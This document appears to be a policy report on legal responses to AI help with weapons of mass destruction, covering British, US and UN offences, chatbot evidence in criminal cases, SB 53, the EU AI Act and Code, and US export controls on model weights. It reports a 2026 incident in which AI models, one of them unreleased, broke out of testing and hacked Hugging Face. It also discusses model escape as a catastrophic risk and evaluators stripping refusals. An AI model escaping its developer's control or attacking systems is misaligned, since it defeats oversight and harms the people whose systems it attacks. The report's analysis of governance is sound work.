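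The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says offenders take off-the-shelf models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. Britain had already banned the images, but not the adapted models. The factsheet says the new offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence itself contains no exemption for developers, so their protection depends on the words "for use for", since a company that makes a general image model has not made it to produce abuse images.

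The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers set a date. The first provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late July, the official text still showed the image-generator offence as not in force. Another part of the Act, on possessing and publishing certain pornography, took effect on 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026).

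The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains a narrower offence in Article 11, "Misuse of devices". It covers producing, obtaining, possessing, selling or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences such as illegal access and interference with data. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted intentionally and without right, and intended the device or program to be used for one of those offences. The article excludes authorised testing and protection of computer systems. States must punish accomplices but may choose whether to punish attempts, and they set the penalties themselves. The article doesn't cover weapons, but governments have already negotiated its wording on tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

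British peers wanted to go further than either of these texts. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed an offence of creating or supplying a chatbot that produces "tactics or target selection for, terrorist offences", again with a five-year maximum (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Her text required no intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a supplier might have been guilty because of a single bad answer. It would also have punished suppliers who had not assessed the risk of such output. Peers backed chatbot offences in March 2026, but MPs rejected them in April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). On 14 April the minister, Sarah Jones, called regulation "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law for chatbots and said it would also apply to foreign companies (Hansard, 2026). Two days later the Lords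 voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the offences (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

### AI help in criminal cases so far

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution over a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon in which AI help formed part of the charge. The closest cases involve explosives, guns and poison, with AI records used as evidence.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that federal authorities found records of him asking an AI chat program how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate and fuel. The FBI described his research in its complaint against Daniel Park, whom it accused of supplying large amounts of the chemicals. Park died in custody that June, so the case never went to trial. Officials also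 said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but he had died and could not be prosecuted.

A poisoning case in North Carolina shows that prosecution can be hard even when chat records exist. Prosecutors charged Cheryl Gates in 2025 with attempted murder and food contamination, then dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. Her husband is now suing OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that his complaint includes screenshots allegedly showing ChatGPT telling her how much oleander could be fatal. She had told the chatbot that she feared he would poison her. If a person lies to a chatbot about her purpose, the log alone may not prove what she intended.

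The prosecution of Phoenix Ikner, accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, also involves chatbot evidence. State Attorney Jack Campbell told WPTV that chatbot records often show what suspects were doing and thinking (*Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*). Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

Florida is also investigating whether OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. Attorney General James Uthmeier opened the criminal investigation in April 2026 (Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026)). He said ChatGPT had advised Ikner on ammunition, timing and location. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged a crime (Gold (2026), *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT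 maker OpenAI*). Uthmeier sued the company on 1 June and made a further filing in September (Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No criminal charge appears to have followed. In September he also proposed a law creating criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy (2026), *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), which suggests he doubts existing law is enough.

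### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Florida investigation depends on what people at OpenAI knew, and an AI resolution would have to settle for every state what a person must know or intend to be criminally liable. Someone who gives a stranger a model that can help design a toxin acts with *intent* if he wants the stranger to make a weapon. He acts with *knowledge* if he doesn't care about the outcome but is aware that the stranger plans to make one. He is *reckless* if he knows there is a serious risk that the stranger will make one and unreasonably ignores it.

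Requiring intent would protect the most people from wrongful prosecution, but it would miss a dealer who sells to a known terrorist purely for the money. A knowledge standard would cover that dealer. A recklessness standard would cover many more people, including some developers, and would make their own safety tests evidence against them. In *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), legal experts told AFP that negligence and recklessness were the most plausible charges against OpenAI. One of them, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, thought a clear case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk. A company worried about such a charge therefore has a reason not to look for risks, or at least not to record them.

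A legislature could protect developers who test their models and meet a set standard of care, but that standard would then be the real rule, and a regulator could enforce it without proving a crime. Knowledge seems the better minimum for a criminal offence. Courts in many countries treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it, so a developer could not avoid liability simply by refusing to read warnings about a particular customer.

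### Four people under these laws

A man who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and gets a refusal has not violated section 842(p), which punishes people who give instructions. He hasn't conspired with anyone either, because a chatbot is not a person. One question is probably not a substantial step towards making a weapon, though prosecutors could use the chat log as evidence if he then bought the chemicals. British prosecutors might charge him with preparing terrorism if they could prove that he meant to carry out an attack. A resolution that required states to punish the question itself would also cover novelists and worried parents who ask it.

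The second person takes an open-weight model, trains it further on data about toxins, and posts it for his followers with a call to kill people. Section 842(p) should cover him if model weights count as "information" about making a weapon, which is uncertain. The Biological Weapons Act probably doesn't cover the model. An offence based on the British image-generator law would clearly apply, because he adapted a program for use in making weapons.

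His case is much harder if he removes all of the model's refusals because he dislikes censorship, and posts the result without mentioning weapons. The model will now answer questions about nerve agents, but also about drugs, sex and politics. He doesn't intend an attack or know of anyone planning one, and he hasn't adapted the model "primarily" for weapons. Only an offence based on recklessness would clearly cover him. Governments that want to stop such releases could do so more directly with rules on publishing weights than with a weapons offence.

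A vaccine researcher might train a model to predict which mutations would let a virus escape immunity, and the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Sections 175 and 229 and the Biological Weapons Act do not criminalise her work because her purpose is peaceful. Many people have good reasons to model viruses, so the British image-generator offence would be a bad template for laws covering her field. It has no general research defence and requires defendants to prove their innocence on several points, which Parliament could accept for child abuse images because almost nobody has a good reason to generate them.

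The last person runs a company whose general-purpose model gives a terrorist useful advice. If she didn't know about him, section 842(p) doesn't apply, and neither would a tool offence that required intent or knowledge. Under Baroness Kidron's wording, she could still face prison. But suppose her staff had told her that he was planning an attack, and she had told them to keep serving him. The knowledge version of section 842(p) could then apply, if a court treated the chatbot's answers as information that she distributed. A new offence should settle that question by expressly covering continued access to a model.

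### A separate offence, a longer sentence or no change

These cases suggest that few people fall outside existing law. American and British law already cover anyone who makes a weapon with AI, and a government with similar laws could reasonably leave them unchanged. Many other states may lack such laws, but restating their existing duty to legislate, this time mentioning AI, would not give them lawyers or money.

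A legislature could instead treat the use of AI as an aggravating factor, which allows a longer sentence. This would change little for the main weapons offences, because sections 175 and 229 and the Biological Weapons Act already allow very long terms. It is also hard to say why someone who learned to make a nerve agent from a chatbot deserves more prison time than someone who learned from a library.

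A separate offence is most useful for prosecuting someone who supplies an adapted model. If the resolution included one, courts would not have to decide whether the model's weights are "information" or "equipment", and police could act before anyone builds a weapon. However, a defendant could argue that a new AI offence proves the older offences did not cover AI. Drafters can reduce that risk by writing "by any means, including artificial intelligence".

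### Vagueness, speech and research

If an offence depends only on what a model can do, it is hard to tell when the model has been "adapted for" weapons, because almost any change that makes it better at chemistry also makes it better at chemical weapons. This is less of a problem if prosecutors must also prove what the person intended or knew. A resolution would still need to define "adapt". Otherwise, states could define it differently, as they did with "terrorist act", which Resolution 1373 left undefined.

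The Congressional Research Service recounts that section 842(p) itself took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A draft in the US Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) covered information that someone intended for any federal crime, but Congress eventually limited the offence to crimes of violence. The Justice Department had reported that terrorist "cookbooks" were already easy to find. Deliberate help with a murder is wrong even if the method is in a library, so this finding does not undermine an offence based on intent or knowledge, though critics can use it to argue that punishing one more publisher is pointless. Section 58 is harder to defend because it can apply to a curious reader with no violent purpose, and a government that dislikes journalists could easily abuse a law copied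 from it.

AI companies are also arguing in civil suits that chatbot output is free speech. If American courts agree, the United States may have trouble applying a broad duty to chatbot answers. It could more easily accept a duty close to the one in section 842(p), which Congress has already passed.

Recent evidence supports researchers' worry that criminal law could obstruct safety testing. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), acknowledged that criminal liability for making abuse images had prevented developers from testing whether their models would produce them. The government had to create a power to authorise testers. Weapons testing could face the same problem, since evaluators sometimes remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do, and a poorly drafted law would treat them like someone who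 removes them for terrorists. An intent requirement protects most evaluators, but an express exemption would also reassure university lawyers, who may otherwise stop the work before any prosecutor is involved.

The paragraph below is an illustration and comes from no existing draft. It leaves the offence of making weapons as it is and covers people who supply help, with knowledge as the minimum:

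> *Decides* that all States shall make it a criminal offence for any non-State actor, by any means, including artificial intelligence: (a) to adapt or supply a model, or to supply instructions or other assistance, with the intent that any person use it to make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon; or (b) to supply a model, instructions or other assistance to a person, or to continue that person's access to a model, knowing that the person intends such use; shall punish attempts to commit these offences; and shall ensure that research, teaching and safety testing for peaceful or protective purposes are not offences under this paragraph;

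## Safeguard duties on developers in California and the European Union

Criminal law can punish developers who knowingly keep serving a terrorist, but it does not specify what they must test before releasing a model or what they must do if the tests go badly. Laws in California and the European Union cover both points and already bind the companies that build the most advanced models. These laws differ in how much discretion they give developers, which the Council would also have to decide.

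### Four kinds of duty

Suppose a company finds that its new model can explain how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. A law could respond with any of four duties:

- *Disclose a plan.* The company must publish how it handles such findings, and it complies even if the plan is weak.
- *Follow the plan.* The company must keep the promises it has published, whatever they are.
- *Meet a set safeguard.* The company must take a step that the law names, such as blocking questions about growing viruses.
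- *Achieve a result.* The company must not release the model while the danger is above a stated level, but may choose how to reduce it.

A duty to disclose or follow a plan lets the company decide how much risk is too much. If the law instead requires a specific safeguard or result, a legislature or regulator makes that decision and needs enough expertise to make it sensibly.

### California's SB 53

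Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose models, which it identifies by training compute. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

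A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it reviews those measures before release, whether outsiders check its work, and how it protects unreleased weights. SB 53 doesn't specify what the approach should be. A developer could set its danger threshold very high, or write that managers will weigh risks against benefits, and its framework would still seem to satisfy the law.

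The framework is binding once the developer publishes it, because the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. But the developer can change the framework, and SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company might therefore weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. It is unclear whether a court would accept a change timed this way.

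The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model. The relevant one here is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who wants to make or release a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. The other two are autonomous crime, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user.

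The Californian definition is narrower than Resolution 1540, which has no minimum number of victims. A model that could help someone poison 30 people with a nerve agent would fall outside it, although every state must already prohibit making the agent for that purpose. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion, which a California State Assembly analysis lists among the bill's late amendments, sensibly keeps textbook facts from counting as catastrophic risks. However, a model may be dangerous because it collects steps from fifty papers, corrects the errors and answers follow-up questions. A developer could argue that all of this information was already public, and the state would have to argue that its form was different.

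SB 53 requires any frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

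Regulators often cannot tell from a published document whether a company is doing what it promised, so SB 53 protects employees who report problems. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovers that the company ignored a bad test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

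The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that skips its transparency report faces no fine under it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems largely right, since SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or approve a framework.

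### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that also depends mainly on training compute. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing). They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (quoted in RGPD's *Article 55*), report serious incidents and keep their models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

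Article 55's duty to "mitigate" requires a result, but the article does not state how far the risk must fall. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Independent experts under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*, unless it follows an official European standard. Even for companies that sign, the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

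Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever other risks it finds. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that this includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could do. The risk covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it. Unlike SB 53, the Code sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the model's help to reach an expert's level. It would therefore cover a model that helps a beginner with a step any trained chemist finds easy, if that help significantly lowers the barrier.

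The company must then write scenarios in which someone uses the model to cause harm, and test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code suggests, among other methods, a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. For weapons risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require, and leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something or users get around its safeguards.

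The most important rule for weapons misuse is Measure 4.2. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take suitable measures, including keeping the model off the market, restricting it, or withdrawing or recalling it where necessary, and then repeat the assessment. SB 53 has no such rule. Its nearest equivalent requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release.

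Each company still decides what counts as acceptable, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions. The Code limits this freedom by making the company justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the office a report containing all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. An official can therefore check the company's reasoning, which is hard to do from a Californian summary.

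The Code prescribes few specific safeguards. It gives examples, such as filtering training data, blocking dangerous questions and limiting access to vetted users, and lets companies choose among them. The chosen safeguards must be robust enough against people who try to trick or retrain the model. The security rules are more exact. Companies must plan for outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A regulator can test a company's defences against that description far more easily than against a requirement for "adequate" security.

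### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

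The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. The experts who drafted the chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the EU has trouble finding that many specialists, most UN members could not copy its system.

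### New York, Illinois, China and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed this clear duty to achieve a result and brought the law close to California's. The remaining differences are mostly in enforcement. An office in New York's financial regulator oversees the law, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million.

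Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An outside auditor can compare a developer's records with its published promises, which would address ARI's complaint that the authorities learn of breaches by luck. An audit is less useful if the promises are weak, because the auditor can only confirm that the company followed a bad plan. Auditors also need weapons expertise to judge whether a test of a model's biology skills was adequate, and few firms have it.

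China regulates AI services before they reach the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI must prevent illegal content, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the authorities. Under a technical standard used alongside the measures, providers are expected to test their models on questions the models should refuse, with a minimum refusal rate of 95 per cent. This is much more exact than anything in SB 53 or the Code, but a model could still pass after answering 25 of 500 such questions, and even one good answer about nerve agents may be too many. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern political content, discrimination and private rights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2025 warns about models spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons,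 but it is non-binding guidance.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it would not satisfy a resolution that required legal duties for developers.

| Law or text | Main kind of duty | Would a developer have to hold back a model that could help make a weapon? |
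|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Disclose a plan and follow it | Only if its own framework requires this |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Achieve a result, without a stated level | Yes, if nothing less would mitigate the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Follow a plan, with some set safeguards | Yes, once it finds the risk unacceptable |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Disclose a plan and follow it | Only if its own plan requires this |
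| Illinois SB 315 | Set safeguard: an independent audit | Not because of the audit alone |
| Chinese rules on public services | Set safeguards, and results for content | Possibly, though officials look mainly for other risks |
| White House accord | None in law | No |

The company with the virus model would therefore have different duties in California and the EU. In California, it could release the model if its framework allowed this and it published an honest summary of the tests. As a signatory of the EU Code, it would have to assess the risk and hold the model back if the risk was unacceptable. If it judged the risk acceptable but the AI Office disagreed, the Commission could intervene. Of the seven sets of rules, only the EU's clearly allow an authority to overrule the company because of weapons risk.

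### Enforcement so far

The first enforcement actions have concerned cyber incidents, and none appears to involve a weapon. The earliest arose from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. France raised this accident, among others, at the Security Council.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but the Commission seems not to have opened a formal one. As of mid-October it had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It sent both companies more questions on 6 November, and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI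 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official telling reporters that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. This exemption could also matter for weapons if an employee used an unreleased model to design a pathogen, or if someone stole the model. A resolution could avoid the dispute by explicitly covering internal use, as SB 53 does.

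California has gone further, though apparently without using its AI law, SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the suit may still rely on SB 53.

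One likely reason for this choice is the remedy. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 gives him a civil penalty for breaches of its developer duties but does not mention court orders to improve a company's testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. The case still suggests that a resolution should require national authorities to have the power to stop or change dangerous practices as well as fine companies for them.

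### States with no frontier developer

The experts who drafted the EU chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Most UN members have no such company, so a duty on developers alone would change little in those countries.

The EU's rules cover any provider that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, as *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains, so a Californian company must comply or give up European customers. A country of three million people could pass the same law, but a developer might leave that market rather than prepare a separate report for it. Small states would have more influence if they accepted tests done for another regulator and asked only to see the results. They could also adopt a common rule with their neighbours.

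A state could also regulate the businesses it does have, such as companies whose data centres store or run models for foreign customers. It could require these companies to remove a model after an authority finds that someone has adapted it to help make weapons. The companies would not need to test anything themselves. Removal would make the model harder to find and run, though it would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

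A state could require the cloud companies that rent out computers for training and modifying models to check who their customers are. This would help investigators trace a modified model. It would be less useful for prevention, because retraining an open-weight model can take very little computing power, and the customer would look like thousands of others. A rule covering all of them would be expensive and would collect information about many people who had done nothing suspicious.

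Public procurement is probably the easiest place to start. A government could buy AI services for its ministries, hospitals and universities only from developers that have tested for weapons risk and share the results with a regulator. This needs no new inspectorate, since officials already set conditions in contracts. But the conditions would not apply to private purchases, and terrorists are unlikely to use AI services bought by a government.

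Requiring all of these measures from every state would be wasteful. The Council could require each state to regulate developers, hosts and cloud companies "operating in its territory", so that a state's duty grows with its industry. The word "appropriate" in Resolution 1540 has a similar effect, but it also lets governments with large industries argue that they need to do little.

### Cost, home-state control and secrecy

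Small developers worry that they cannot afford the tests and reports that large companies can. A serious test of biological capabilities needs specialists, and possibly a study with human participants. SB 53 limits its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. The EU Code allows smaller companies to submit less detailed reports and to ask the AI Office for help. But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. The Californian legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need another law. A better compromise would reduce the paperwork for small companies but still require testing for any model that might be dangerous. Governments could pay for the tests or run them themselves.

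A second complaint is that the few countries where developers are based would end up regulating for everyone. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so other countries would depend on how strictly the US, Californian and Chinese governments enforced the rules. California's law is an unreliable basis for this because federal law overrides it wherever the two conflict. If Congress overrode it and passed nothing similar, the United States could be in breach of the resolution.

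Home states have real advantages because they can inspect offices, question employees and act before a release. Without a resolution, other countries still depend on those states but have no right to complain. A binding duty would at least give them a legal basis for asking what the home state had done. It would also partly answer OpenAI's objection to being singled out, because its competitors abroad would face the same duty. But the United States and China both hold vetoes, and the Council seems very unlikely ever to condemn either of them for lax enforcement.

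Critics of secrecy point out that the public would see very little. SB 53 allows redactions and exempts reports on internal models from the state's public records law. The EU Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders can hardly judge from a page of general statements whether a company tested its models honestly. For most products, this would be a strong argument for full publication, but a detailed report on weapons-related tests could show a reader which questions get past a model's safeguards and which answers were correct.

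The usual solution is to give the regulator the full text and the public a summary. In the EU, the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks within five business days of their approval. California only requires the developer to keep the unredacted version, so an official has to suspect something before asking for it. A resolution should follow the EU here, but it should not require governments to send full test results to the UN, because few would agree and each additional copy would increase the risk of a leak.

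The following paragraph is an illustration and comes from no existing draft. It combines the duty to follow a plan with a required result, and leaves the definition of a covered model to a separate paragraph:

> *Decides* that all States shall require any developer of a covered model operating in their territory: (a) to test, before release and before extensive internal use, whether the model could significantly help a non-State actor to make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon; (b) to adopt and follow a written plan for reducing that risk, and to give the plan and the test results in full to a national authority; and (c) to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model for as long as its safeguards do not prevent such help; shall require companies in their territory that host models for others to stop hosting a model when the authority finds that it provides such help; and shall give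 the authority power to order compliance and to impose effective penalties;

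## The United States export rule on AI model weights

Many of a developer's safeguards stop working once someone steals or buys a copy of the model's weights. In January 2025 the US government tried to control where copies went by adding the weights of some advanced models to its export control list. These would have been the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. The text is still useful to someone drafting a resolution because it specified which weights were covered, who could receive a copy and how the recipient had to store it.

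### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, a control-list entry for technology. The entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

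The threshold could also rise. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. Suppose a company published a model as capable as a closed one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Closed models below that figure would then leave the list, presumably because there is little point in restricting them when people can download an equally good model. Companies would have had to estimate how many operations it takes to match a given model, since nobody can look this up, and better training methods would keep lowering the number. The rule let them ask the bureau to confirm their classification.

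Open-weight models needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called this the agency's general practice, since US export law does not normally restrict published information. It also cited a 2024 report by another part of the Commerce Department, which had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its model to one laboratory in Warsaw, but not to post the same file online for everyone.

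As one reason for the rule, the bureau cited an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. Its example was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that gives amateurs protocols and helps them fix mistakes. A specialised model like that could easily need far less than 10²⁶ operations, so the rule might not have covered it. The rule was aimed mainly at states, especially China.

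### Who could receive a copy

Exporters needed a licence to export to any country. The bureau would presume denial if the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, which included Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The partner list left out 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Since Taiwan is not a UN member, companies headquartered in 175 of the 193 UN member states would have faced a presumption of denial.

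An exception let companies from the partner countries receive weights at home without a licence, and store them in most other countries if the data centre met certain security conditions. The exception did not cover storage in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The rule also covered weights made abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips, including versions that someone had trained further or compressed. Without this part, a US company could have avoided the licence by training its model overseas. The rule warned cloud companies that, if they helped a customer from outside the partner countries train a model above the threshold, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

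The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, which leaves the weights with the company. A biologist in Nairobi could therefore ask the most advanced model anything its developer allowed, even though her university could not easily obtain a copy. This makes some sense for preventing weapons misuse, since the developer can still refuse or report a request. But the protection then depends on the developer's safeguards, which the rule did not regulate.

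### How recipients had to store the weights

Data centres outside the partner countries that stored weights under the exception had to meet the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The company had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, vet staff who could enter alone, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal. Rooms with the main servers could not have windows.

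One condition used the size of the file as a defence. The company had to limit how quickly data could leave through any connection that gave access to the weights. If a thief could copy the whole file through the connection in six months or less, it could offer only narrow functions, such as answering questions. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes. Six months is about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds, so the limit comes to

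$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1.58 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 63{,}000\ \text{bytes per second}.$$

A chatbot answering a few hundred people at once sends out text at roughly that speed. The company could still run it, but would have to make sure users could extract only answers.

These storage conditions did not apply to a company that kept its weights in California, because storing a file within the United States is not an export. The only defences against a thief who broke into an American data centre would have been those that the company had chosen or that other laws required. This is a serious gap if the aim is to keep weights from terrorists, because most of the models above the threshold were in the United States.

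### Withdrawal and replacement

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was withdrawing the rule, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Industry and US allies had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These complaints were about the whole rule, which also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that controls on weights could not work, though it does show that favouring some countries antagonises others.

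For the next eighteen months, 4E091 stayed in the regulations but the bureau did not enforce it. On 19 November 2026, a new rule removed the entry and most of the rest of the 2025 framework. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. It also requires licences for many chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

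US policy has moved from controlling model weights to controlling hardware. In 2025 the government wanted to require licences for exporting copies of the weights, but not for using the model remotely. It now restricts remote use of chips and has no entry for weights on its export control list. Under a general rule in US law, an exporter still needs a licence for an unpublished model if it knows that the recipient will use the model to make chemical or biological weapons. But it no longer needs a licence just because the model is powerful.

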